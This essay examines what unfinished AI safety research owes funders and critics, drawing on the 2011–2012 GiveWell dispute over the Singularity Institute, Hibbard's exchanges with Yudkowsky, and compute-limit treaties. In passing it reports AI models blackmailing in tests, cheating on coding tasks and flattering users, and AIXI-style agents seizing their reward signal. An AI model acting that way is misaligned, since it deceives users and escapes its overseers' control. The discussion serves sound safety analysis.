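# What AI safety research should report before it has a complete solution

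## Background: unfinished safety research and the 2011–2012 dispute over the Singularity Institute

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (2026), a set of lecture notes for mathematicians entering the field, divides this into two problems. The first is choosing a target, which is a view of how an AI system, or a whole collection of them, ought to act. The second is the technical problem of making real systems match that target.

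Some AI safety research gives quick results. A team can change how it trains a chatbot, measure how often the new version misleads its users, and publish within months. Long-horizon safety research aims to make AI systems safe when they are more capable than the people who supervise them. Its final result is years away, and nobody can yet test the work in full. That result would be a complete solution, meaning a method, together with the evidence for it, that would justify building and using a highly capable AI system.

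While their work is unfinished, researchers draw salaries, publish, and ask others for money or more time. In a progress report, they explain to readers outside the group what they set out to do, what they have found so far, and what is still missing. The report may be a monthly update, a plan with a grade for each goal, a list of unsolved problems, or a company's statement about the dangers of its own models.

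### Why progress is hard to show

The research is about a system that does not exist yet. According to the Iliad contributors, a central challenge of alignment is that researchers must reason about superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, before they exist and before anyone can learn from mistakes. In 2011 there was no general-purpose AI to experiment on at all. By 2026 researchers can experiment on models that carry out long pieces of work on their own, which is a large improvement. Applying the results to more capable successors still requires an inference, and whoever reports on the experiments has to argue for it.

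The final test may also come only once. Luke Muehlhauser, who had just become director of a small charity called the Singularity Institute, told supporters in December 2011, "We can't try an intelligence explosion and see how it turns out" (Muehlhauser 2011, *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*). An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI improves its own design, the improved version does the same, and the result soon far exceeds human ability. How much this matters depends on whether AI capability rises gradually or jumps. With gradual progress, each generation of systems partly tests the methods meant for the next, and a research group has something to report every year. Those earlier tests may be worth little if capability jumps. People in the field still disagree about which will happen, so readers need to know which one a research group assumes.

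AI safety also lacks an agreed measure, whereas AI capability has several. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes one of these, the "time horizon", which is the length of the hardest task, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, at which a system still succeeds about half the time. On a suite of software tasks, it has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. For safety, Levine, a mathematician recruiting other mathematicians, proposes aiming at three properties. People should be able to understand an AI's internal workings and steer its behaviour predictably, and its interactions with people and other AIs should have a good overall effect. The work of defining and measuring these properties still lay ahead in September 2026, but he thinks it is within reach, given great mathematical effort.

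A bad measure can be worse than none. Levine gives the example of a content recommender that is meant to benefit users. Its makers don't define "benefit" and score the recommender by how much time people spend on the platform, so material that leaves users angry or misinformed scores well. A research group that counts its papers because they are easy to count runs much the same risk.

### Who reads a progress report

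Funders have to decide whether to start, continue or stop giving, usually without being able to judge the technical work themselves. Other researchers want to know whether a problem is worth their time and whether they can build on a result without having to contact its author. Critics need reasoning specific enough to check for mistakes. Regulators, who hardly figured in the early discussions, have to decide the narrower and more urgent question of whether a company may release a particular system on the evidence it has, and what it must disclose. Members of the public have to decide whom to believe and whether they are willing to have the work continue at all.

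One document cannot easily serve all of these readers. A donor might be satisfied by evidence that a group hires well and keeps its books in order, but a mathematician would learn nothing from that and might instead be satisfied by a theorem, which would tell the donor nothing. Much of the dispute over the Singularity Institute arose because different kinds of readers wanted different things, and because the organisation had, until shortly before, reported very little to any of them.

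### The Institute and the charity evaluator

The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Its staff believed that someone might well build an artificial general intelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way, within the next 20 to 100 years. They thought that such a machine would pursue goals, that people would be unable to stop it, and that almost any goals its builders had not chosen with great care would end in disaster. The Institute called a system with acceptable goals "Friendly AI", and it wanted a theory of how to build one before anybody built a system without such goals.

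The Singularity Institute was tiny. In February 2011 its staff told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors, that it spent around $500,000 a year and had an income of $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) had published Karnofsky's view that artificial intelligence carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he also thought the Institute was a poor opportunity for a donor.

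Karnofsky's notes on the 2011 interview show what a funder does when he cannot assess the research. He asked whether the Institute was, in stockbrokers' terms, a "hold" (keep donating if you already do) or a "sell". His intuition was that its work would not help, but he gave that intuition little weight because he knew little about AI. He therefore asked for evidence he could assess, namely achievements that many people had attempted and few had managed, such as patents, publications or commercial products, even though the mission did not strictly require them. He reasoned that people with rare insight ought to be able to turn some of it into results that outsiders recognise, and that trying to do so would hold them accountable to something besides their own intuitions.

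The staff accepted part of Karnofsky's criticism. They said they were trying to publish in academic journals and had little to show so far because they kept changing course. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and main researcher, had begun designing a programming language called Flare and then decided it was the wrong problem. They disagreed with Karnofsky about products, because knowledge useful for building general AI might help the wrong people (a worry that years later led MIRI to keep most of its new research private). Karnofsky thought speech recognition or translation software would be harmless enough. Both sides agreed that a tiny chance of saving the world was not a sufficient reason to donate, so the Institute could not just point to the size of the stakes when someone asked what it had done.

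### The questions of November 2011

In August 2011 the Institute released its first strategic plan. *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) presented it as part of an effort to become more transparent. Muehlhauser, who had worked on the plan as an intern, became executive director that November and within hours invited questions on Less Wrong, the web forum where the Institute's supporters gathered.

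A commenter, quartz, asked Muehlhauser how he would deal with the Institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". When Muehlhauser asked what sort of rigour was meant, quartz described mathematical analysis good enough for a leading machine-learning conference, with technical results clear and modular enough for other researchers to use. Within 15 years, quartz wanted a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI to put on the shelf beside the standard works on causality, computation and information theory. The 15 years ended in November 2026, when the nearest things to such a book were the Iliad lecture notes, Levine's survey with its open problems, and notes from a few university courses. A graduate course in Toronto, the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), was then in its final weeks, and its organisers described many foundational questions in the field as still open.

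Muehlhauser replied on video in December. He had at first taken the question to be about academic journals, and he explained that the Institute did not try harder to publish in them because more people read blog posts, most of an author's hours go into revisions after acceptance, reviewers dislike strange topics, and publication takes between four months and two years. He preferred the model of the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers put an unsolved problem on his blog and 27 people solved it in 37 days and 800 comments. He thought the textbook sounded wonderful, provided that it left out instructions for building dangerous systems, and he agreed that the research would have to speed up. He estimated that the thinking was already done for 30 to 40 papers that no one had yet written.

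These are decent reasons for avoiding journals, but they are a weaker answer to the request for rigour, because the Polymath participants could all see what would count as solving Gowers's problem and nobody could say that of Friendly AI. Muehlhauser's answer to quartz also gave no intermediate target, so a reader in 2016 could not have told whether the book was on schedule.

Other people in the thread, *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute* (2011), raised the same issue. One asked how the Institute measured its progress and when, by that measure, it expected to finish. Another asserted that practically no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he did. Another commenter reported that the philosopher David Chalmers considered the Institute's work on decision theory a major advance but was frustrated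 that academic specialists had heard so little about it. Specialists' unfamiliarity with the work probably explains the standoff better than either side's opinion of it. Muehlhauser admitted some months later that the Institute had never written up its main technical result, a theory of rational choice called timeless decision theory, in the format and vocabulary of the researchers best placed to judge it.

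The most persistent commenter asked about the Institute's strategy. Yudkowsky had spent several years writing essays on rationality, partly to recruit researchers, but as far as the commenter could see, the essays had not yet brought in a single full-time one. The commenter asked whether the Institute had expected this. A member of the Institute's circle replied by describing growing interest from talented mathematicians and the team the Institute might assemble with better funding. "You didn't answer my questions directly," the commenter wrote, and proposed that the Institute publish its reasons for every major strategic decision and the metrics it kept for evaluating its projects. Outsiders could then catch errors, and donors could see that the decisions were well reasoned.

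Muehlhauser agreed in principle but said the writing would take too much time. The strategic plan alone had taken him more than 100 hours, and he expected to learn more from an hour each with two well-informed colleagues than from four hours spent writing up his thinking for casual readers. His colleague Anna Salamon then weakened this defence a little. She wrote that she had given the same excuse herself and that it had been a rationalisation; her real motive was to avoid alienating people and starting conflicts whose outcome she could not predict. Her admission was unusually frank, and the motive is probably common.

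### Karnofsky's critique of May 2012

Six months later, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. In part of the post, he makes a technical argument that AI could work as a "tool" that displays answers and leaves people to act on them, and that the Institute had ignored this safer option. The rest is mostly about what the Institute had and had not shown, and those complaints are valid whether or not one accepts the argument about tools.

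Karnofsky's first criticism was that the Institute's arguments were vague. He had read most of its publications and talked for hours with its supporters, but he did not claim to have refuted its case, because "SI's own arguments are too vague for such a rebuttal to be possible." Each of his objections had many possible answers, and he could not tell which of them the Institute would defend. Researchers can fix this problem before they have solved anything, since they only need to commit to a position.

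He returned to his 2011 request under the heading "resistance to feedback loops", meaning resistance to regular contact with the outside world that would tell the staff when they were wrong. A business gets this contact from its customers, but a charity has to create a substitute, and he thought the Institute kept passing up chances to do so. It could have sought endorsements from impressive people, or built something harmless and useful that others would recognise as an innovation. He thought the need was especially great because the Institute's goals were so ambitious and because its staff and supporters credited themselves with unusual insight into rationality, on what he considered little evidence.

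He gave the new plan and the monthly updates some credit for improving transparency. But he found in them no clear metric or goal by which the Institute agreed to be measured, except ones that were very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. One of those updates, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), includes news of the speakers booked for the Institute's next conference. He had never seen the Institute say that it had fallen short and explain what it would change. He also knew of no satisfactory public account of the theft of $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, when its budget for the year was $541,080.

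Finally, he thought the Institute's output was low. It published few papers for the size of its staff, and most of its time seemed to go to forum posts, rationality training and popular books, which were only loosely connected to a theory of Friendly AI.

Karnofsky did not ask to see a design for a Friendly AI, and a finished theory would not have satisfied him. He imagined the Institute completing a formal argument that its system was safe, having 100 of the world's best-qualified people check it, and then switching the system on. He put the chance of catastrophe in that case above 90%. In the November thread, Wei Dai had pointed out that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still regularly prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof or their formal definition of "secure" was wrong. Karnofsky quoted this comment and added that complex plans "usually fail when unaccompanied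 by feedback loops". The Institute saw progress as theory that got closer to a proof, whereas Karnofsky wanted theory tested by experiment, and more untested theory would have moved him very little.

He promised to read up to 50,000 words of officially approved reply, and said that this, or better achievements or endorsements, might change his mind. Until then, he advised donors who cared about such risks to put their money in a fund for later use.

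### What the Institute conceded and what it disputed

Muehlhauser had seen a draft, and Karnofsky printed his response at the top of the post. Muehlhauser wrote that the complaints were generally either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered by the Institute in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this as a significant point in the Institute's favour.

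In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. The Institute now had a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a list of its research problems with references, and more peer-reviewed papers due in 2012 than in all its previous years together. Much of the list was housekeeping, such as a donor database and having several people watch the bank accounts, and he claimed only that the Institute was finally reaching a "basic" level of function. When a colleague suggested that the improvements had depended on extra funding, Muehlhauser disagreed. The list of research problems had taken him 16 hours to write, and several bibliographies and introductory websites had taken 10 to 25 hours each. These figures are hard to reconcile with his argument the previous autumn that transparency took too many resources, since a group can state which problems it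 is working on after about two days' work, even if a full strategic plan takes much more.

Muehlhauser (2012) gave his full answer in July, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He agreed that the Institute's arguments were often vague and attributed this to limited resources. There were hundreds of arguments and objections to write up, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unusually fast writer, would need more than two years for a book that covered a fraction of them. Muehlhauser left most of the tool question to a separate reply by Yudkowsky. Karnofsky also expected later technology to make any early theory of Friendliness irrelevant, which Muehlhauser thought misunderstood the project. He replied that the Institute wanted to assemble experts in foreseeing what a mathematical description of an AI would mean for things humans value, rather than relying on a single design. Part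 of their job would be to notice when a line of research had become obsolete.

Muehlhauser partly conceded the point about feedback loops. He wrote that the Institute ought to test itself wherever it could, but that this was particularly hard for an organisation engaged in long-term forecasting, because 30 years "is not a 'tight' feedback loop in the slightest". He added that commercial products would distract it from its mission. The difficulty is real, but his next example weakens it as an excuse. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, worked on the same questions over the same horizon, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that it had many peer-reviewed publications and major awards. That record means that competent outsiders had examined the work in stages, which was most of what Karnofsky had been asking for, though it does not prove that the group's conclusions about the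 far future were right.

Muehlhauser answered the charge that the Institute did little research by saying that it had deliberately built a movement first. He said a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and until very recently the Institute could get neither. This strategy is coherent, but a group that is recruiting can report on recruitment, and the commenter from the previous November had asked for that figure. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, a reader asked how he could know that his money was not paying for movement-building that led to no real progress. Muehlhauser said he sympathised, and that he had been lobbying for a published list of open problems ever since the Institute hired him.

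He also admitted doubting whether detailed reports help raise money. They might win donors over by showing them what their money does. But donors might instead give out of general goodwill, in which case every additional statement is one more thing for them to disagree with, and a newsletter that repeats the same few points would raise more. He feared that the second account was closer to the truth. Several readers told him that the long reply had made them more eager to give, and two immediately announced donations, of $3,000 and $1,100. Another said that one bad argument in Yudkowsky's reply had lowered his opinion of the Institute. Commenters on a 2012 forum post are a weak sample, but the incentive he described is real, and it pushes any group that relies on donations to say less.

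A few days later, Muehlhauser published the kind of document that Karnofsky had said he never saw. *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012) reviews the plan goal by goal. Its successes included the launch of a separate organisation for rationality training, but the Institute had done little to estimate current levels of AI risk and little of its planned public outreach. Muehlhauser judged the Institute "a bit behind" where he had hoped it would be. The plan had no timetable, so he judged progress by his recollection that he had hoped to finish most of it by the end of 2012. He had never expected to achieve the mission's central goal, solving open problems in the theory of Friendly AI, by then. As a first step towards that goal, Yudkowsky was due to begin in late August a series of posts setting out the problems. In late September, a reader asked in a comment whether the series was still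 in development.

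## May critics demand a concrete design?

A concrete design describes an AI system, or a method for training one, in enough detail for someone else to build it or show how it fails. Karnofsky never asked the Singularity Institute for one. Other critics of AI safety research have come closer to asking, and the researchers have often demanded one from their critics. Anyone writing a progress report needs to know whether this demand is fair, because a group that must present a design will have nothing to report for most of its existence.

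### The case for the demand

One reason to demand a design is that nobody can refute a vague claim. Karnofsky made this complaint in 2012, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) repeated it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their AI company, Mechanize. They were criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Barnett et al. concede that it would be unreasonable to ask for direct evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists. But they want a theory that also predicts something about today's weaker systems, and they call one that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable".

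The best reply is that this justifies asking for precision, and a design is only one way to be precise. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour in current models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, and say that their theory of "alien drives" predicts them. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are familiar human failings, which a theory of "human drives" explains better. Neither side needed a design to have this argument, but to settle it they would have to agree in advance on an observation that the two theories predict differently.

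Another reason to demand a concrete design is that it exposes errors its author cannot see. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that might be producing what it observes and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) reports that Hutter realised, after some discussion with the Institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. Because Hutter had written equations, he could not say that he had meant something else, as most would-be designers do in Yudkowsky's experience.

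But a flaw in one design is informative only if other designs share it. The flaw in Hutter's design is general, since any agent that maximises a reward signal has a motive to seize the signal. A flaw in a detail invented to make a proposal look complete teaches researchers nothing. Researchers can also learn from a much smaller piece of work than a design. In a 2013 comment, Yudkowsky advised people with safety ideas to isolate a subproblem and ask how they could solve it "and know that you've solved it". So critics can fairly ask for some part of the work to be precise enough to be shown wrong, which requires much less than a concrete design.

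Critics also say that whoever asks for money or trust carries the burden of proof. Karnofsky admitted to Yudkowsky in 2012 that he had offered little formal precision himself, but he felt that "the burden of formalization is on SI here". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, applies the rule to warnings, saying that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. The principle is sound, but it settles only who must produce evidence, not how much or what kind. It also applies to a company that wants to run a dangerous machine, which is asking for trust from many more people than a charity is. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* fairly points out that it may be too late by the time anyone has concrete evidence of a catastrophe. But it adds that governments still have to choose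 which dangers to take seriously, and that they give little attention to some, such as alien invasion.

### The case against it

One argument against demanding a concrete design is that nobody can design what nobody yet understands. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's 2018 fictional dialogue about the "rocket alignment problem", set in a world where people have aeroplanes and rockets but have never discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares its initials with MIRI. She worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive, and that nobody can say where to point it instead. Alfonso, who thinks in terms of aeroplanes, wants her to test fins with working engineers or else prove that no version of his plan could succeed.

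Beth wants to know how fast, and at what angle, an ideal cannon on a perfectly round, airless Earth would have to fire a cannonball for it to circle the planet forever. Alfonso points out that nobody will launch a rocket from a cannon. She agrees, but reasons that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so she finds it alarming that nobody can solve it. Some of her colleagues are adding up large numbers of tiny vectors, which the reader recognises as the beginnings of calculus.

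Both projects correspond to real research at MIRI. The cannonball stands for "tiling agents", the problem of how an AI could be sure that the successors it builds will keep to its goals. The vectors stand for logical uncertainty, the problem of how to reason about mathematical facts not yet worked out. An earlier essay version of the analogy, *safety engineering target selection and alignment theory*, takes up a question MIRI often heard about what would go wrong with the rocket if nobody developed calculus. MIRI's concern was that nobody could work out a course at all without the theory, rather than that the rocket would malfunction in a particular way.

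The dialogue shows that a design can be the wrong thing to ask for. If Beth drew a rocket, neither she nor Alfonso could tell whether it would reach the Moon. But the analogy assumes that the research is on the right track, which critics dispute. Readers know that Beth is on the right track because they know calculus and gravity were the missing pieces, but nobody has that assurance about tiling agents. Beth partly admits this when she says that solving the cannonball problem might reveal something fundamental, then adds, "Or maybe not!" She never says how long she would continue before deciding that cannonballs were the wrong problem, and a funder could reasonably ask. A superintelligence is also much harder to test than a rocket, which makes early theory more valuable but also makes a mistaken theory harder to detect.

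When Alfonso proposes adding fins, Beth makes a demand of her own and asks him to sketch the path that his rocket would follow. "It goes from the Earth to the Moon," he says. She asks for a bit more detail, and he refuses because real winds vary. She complains that people like him leave their ideas so loose that nobody can prove them wrong, which is close to what Karnofsky had said about the Institute. Her demand is consistent with her own position because Alfonso claims to know a way to the Moon, while she claims that nobody does.

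A premature design can also do harm by drawing everyone's attention to fixing it. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), which Kaj Sotala co-wrote, urged the Institute to put some effort into imperfect safety measures for the messy AI systems that other people would probably build first. It argues that a strategy with a 40% chance of providing 40% safety would be better than a perfect theory with a 10% chance of success, since 40% of 40% is 16%.

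Yudkowsky replied in the comments that people give figures like 40% to ideas they have not examined. He asked readers to consider an AI that modifies itself a billion times. If each modification has the same independent chance *p* of corrupting its goals, the chance that the goals survive is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000,000. If *p* is one in a million, this is about e^−1000, which is effectively zero. For the goals to have a 40% chance of surviving, *p* would have to be just under one in a billion. He argued that people who are content with 40% never push an idea far enough to discover this.

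The arithmetic is right if the failures are independent. But Yudkowsky found the flaw by stating a mechanism precisely, and people publish designs so that others can do the same. Other commenters defended several layers of imperfect protection, arguing that an error in one need not make the others fail. Yudkowsky accepted such layers as a fallback that might show researchers that they should abandon an approach, but he objected to detecting a fault, correcting it and declaring the AI back on track. He may well be right about that, but his objection is about what to do when a design fails and gives no reason to keep designs from critics.

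The remaining argument is that a person can show that a problem exists without solving it. An engineer can show that a bridge will fall without being able to design its replacement. This seems correct, but whoever points to the problem still has to give evidence for it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) notes that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI, so experts often give their best guess as a probability. It advises policymakers to ask for other expressions of uncertainty as well.

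The existence of a problem also doesn't show that a particular group should receive money to work on it. In the 2011 conversation that GiveWell published, Karnofsky agreed with the Institute's staff that unfriendly AI was an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival), but he still wondered whether to call the Institute a "sell".

### Hibbard and Yudkowsky

In May 2003 Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, each asked the other to be more precise. Hibbard believed that companies and governments would give powerful AI whatever values suited them unless a strong public movement forced regulation on them. On 9 May, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, he complained that the Institute's design recommendations used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. The Institute had defined friendliness,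 but an AI could apply the definition only after becoming superintelligent, because it would first have to know most humans well enough to distinguish what their minds share from what is peculiar to each. Until then the programmers would choose its values, and their employers could dictate the choice.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day that *Creating Friendly AI*, the longest of the documents Hibbard was criticising, was "confessedly incomplete". He said a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory input and computations the AI knows how to perform. He agreed that it was alarming not to have the whole specification yet and said he was working on it. This is a rather good answer about unfinished work, because he concedes the gap and describes what would fill it.

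He was less patient with unfinished work on regulation. On 26 May he challenged supporters of AI regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that they believed would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said every supporter so far had failed to do so.

Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered three days later that his argument rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, "rather than any confidence that I have all the answers". He also drafted a rule. Any learning machine faster than *N* operations per second would have to start with human happiness as the only thing its training rewarded. He guessed that *N* might be 10^15. An algorithm trained by experts would recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. To enforce the rule, he suggested designing powerful chips to shut down if anyone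 used them in large clusters without an inspection certificate. He also proposed treaties with international inspectors. In one version, the government would license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they complied.

Yudkowsky attacked the draft less than two hours later. He wrote that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that testing would not reveal the fault, because the AI would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins. He added that Congress could not understand how little it knew, and that Hibbard had just demonstrated one of democracy's "known bugs".

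Hibbard defended the rule the next morning. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn that human happiness involves family, food, freedom and meaningful work, much as a baby's pleasure in warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's objection would work against any definition of values in observable terms. The Institute had avoided the objection by leaving its own goal undefined, he said, which left a loophole for anyone who wanted to evade the guidelines. The first reply is weak, because a machine can understand what people value without being motivated by it. The second is a valid point against the Institute, whose proposal was hard to attack partly because it contained so little detail.

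Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky held himself to the standard he set for the other. Hibbard demanded rigorous definitions from the Institute, but when Yudkowsky asked him for one enforceable rule, he replied that the danger was reason enough to regulate. Yudkowsky thought the difficulty of the problem excused his own unfinished theory, yet he expected supporters of regulation to have finished theirs. Both demands were partly justified, because regulation coerces people, so somebody must eventually write down exactly what it forbids, and because the Institute hoped to build an AI, which would make its loose definitions dangerous.

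But neither event was close. Hibbard had written on 26 May that real machine intelligence was decades away and that regulating current experiments would be counter-productive, and the Institute was nowhere near building anything. Both were arguing that a problem existed and that one kind of response deserved effort, and neither owed the other a finished product to make that argument. Hibbard's position is slightly better because he denied that he had to do the work and then did it anyway. The weak point in his case was his claim that the probability of unsafe AI without regulation was "close to 1.0", because he never showed how he arrived at that figure. A critic could fairly have pressed him on it, since his whole argument depended on the danger.

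Yudkowsky and Hibbard resumed their quarrel in 2006, when Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter suggesting that an AI built on Hibbard's plan might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a picture from a person. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that Hibbard could always appeal to some better algorithm without saying what it was. By that standard, he argued, he could claim that Friendly AI needed only a computer program, and that choosing the program was an implementation issue. In the same message he called *Creating Friendly AI* a legitimate example of what not to do.

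Both sides gained something from publishing too early. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard credited the Institute's newer theory with removing the undefined words, although he found no published details of its plan to prove that an AI's main goal would never change. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012), he acknowledged a serious mistake in his own design: an AI that valued people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily. He could find this mistake only because he had committed himself to a design. He still rejected the objection about smiling faces, and for the general problem he cited Hutter and Daniel Dewey, which fits Yudkowsky's view that designers seldom accept a refutation from an opponent.

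The half of his rule about happiness failed within hours, but the half about computing power has become a standard idea. Twenty years after the challenge, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) still reported few attempts to draft concrete proposals. By 2025, limits on the computation used in training already appeared in legislation, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

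That November MIRI published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also confine any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to monitored facilities. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would become dangerous, so they set the numbers cautiously and let negotiators change them. Yudkowsky's own institute had thus answered his challenge without knowing how to build a safe AI.

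### Which proposals researchers have to answer

People propose far more solutions to AI safety than anyone has time to refute. One was Karnofsky's "tool" AI, which he modelled on Google Maps. It bothered him that the Institute had published almost nothing about the idea.

In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky pointed out that hardly any well-known thinkers had found the idea of tool AI obvious either. To Ray Kurzweil, the obvious solution was to merge humans with AIs. To Jürgen Schmidhuber, it was to build AIs that value a certain kind of complexity in what they perceive. Hibbard and several others had their own solutions. The leading AI textbook had three and a half pages on Friendly AI and the risks but didn't mention tools. Yudkowsky thought it unfair to call the Institute negligent for not discussing one suggestion among so many.

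This is a fair defence of the Institute's silence before 2012, but it would have been a weak one afterwards, because a funder who had read most of the Institute's work was now saying that the question affected his recommendation. Yudkowsky did then answer at length. "Show me any attempted specification," he wrote, and he would point to the vague parts. Once the author had made those precise, he would show a neutral judge, whom he did not identify, how the mathematics went wrong.

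Karnofsky took up the offer in the comments, using AIXI because Hutter had specified it exactly. He imagined a practical approximation of AIXI. A programmer would have it compute the best plan and print it in readable form. The program could also answer questions about the plan's effects, but it would have no code for carrying the plan out. People would study the plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and only then act on it. Karnofsky thought this was better than working out a theory of Friendliness in advance, because people could experiment.

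Yudkowsky found a problem in the first step, which is that AIXI can only pursue goals about its own sensory input. It predicts that input using every possible program, and those programs may represent the world as atoms or as almost anything else, so its users cannot make a goal refer to a particular object in the outside world. He said that nobody knew how to do this even for a toy universe with a trivial goal. He also admitted that he did not know how to describe Karnofsky's tool formally.

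Karnofsky's rough sketch led Yudkowsky to name a specific unsolved problem, which pages of analogy had not done. The discussion soon returned to analogy. Karnofsky cited the way programmers normally develop software, and Yudkowsky objected that anyone can pick a comparison that suits them.

Researchers probably owe a critic an answer if the proposal is specific enough for an answer to settle something, or if the critic controls a decision that depends on it. Most proposals meet neither condition, and for those it is enough to publish one objection to the whole family, such as the danger of any AI that maximises a measured signal, and send people a link. When researchers choose a proposal to criticise themselves, Yudkowsky's conduct in 2006 is a reasonable model. He told Hibbard that he had looked for a peer-reviewed article to criticise, because people do not expect emails written in thirty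 minutes to meet that standard, and he offered to link to any response.

### What each claim calls for

Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask what the person is claiming. The ordering below is this report's analysis, and no one in these disputes proposed it.

| Claim | What a critic may demand | What the claimant does not owe |
|---|---|---|
| A problem exists | Defined terms, the steps of the argument, evidence, and an observation that would count against it | A solution or a plan for finding one |
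| An agenda deserves funding | A list of problems, a test for having solved each, reasons for thinking they lead to a solution, and conditions for stopping | A concrete design |
| An approach would work | A concrete design, or an exact statement of the part that matters, with its assumptions | Evidence about a finished system |
| A system is safe enough to use | The design, evidence about that particular system, and review by people who did not build it | Certainty |

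The demands grow because mistakes become more harmful. Wrongly believing that a problem exists wastes attention and perhaps some money, but if people wrongly believe that a system is safe, they may not be able to undo the result.

A warning needs more support when the person giving it wants a policy with serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian rule. Anyone who proposes such a policy must offer an enforceable rule and reasons to think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so Yudkowsky's challenge was legitimate, if early. The proposer still does not have to provide a design for a safe AI. Someone who says that nobody could ever solve the problem, or that every current approach will fail, has also gone beyond a warning and must address the more serious approaches one by one.

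Beth's defence works best when she is asking for funding. She has no rocket, but she has a cannonball problem that others can understand and whose solution they would recognise. In 2003 the Institute had a theory with undefined terms and no comparable list of smaller problems. A funder may also ask why this group should get the money rather than another, and the group's record matters more to that question than its mathematics.

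Critics may fairly demand a full, concrete design once someone says that an approach would work. Yudkowsky could require an algorithm from Hibbard, and Hibbard could likewise require definitions from the Institute. An author who believes that the details are too dangerous to publish can be justified in showing them only to a few qualified reviewers, but nobody else is then obliged to believe the claim. Authors who can't show the details to anyone should claim less, for instance that they have an agenda worth funding. Many partial proposals claim something in between, and their authors need to say which steps they have specified and which they only hope to find.

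A good design is not enough for a system that people will actually use, because the builders may have made mistakes in carrying it out. Hibbard wanted designers to convince embedded inspectors, and he compared this to how governments regulate nuclear power. In a public statement in late 2025, tens of thousands of people went further and called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. That condition is reasonable for a machine that nobody could switch off, though it would be absurd for a chatbot.

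### Companies that warn and build

This ordering is hard to apply to a company that warns of catastrophe while building the technology. Scher and colleagues quote several such warnings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10–25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Here both men claim only that a problem exists, so a critic who went by their words alone could ask for little beyond reasons and evidence.

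But the companies also train and sell AI systems. By releasing a system, they claim it is safe enough to use, whatever their executives say, and critics may hold them to that claim. An honest warning does not lower the standard of evidence for the product. If a builder puts the chance of disaster at one in ten, everyone else has, if anything, a reason to ask for more evidence.

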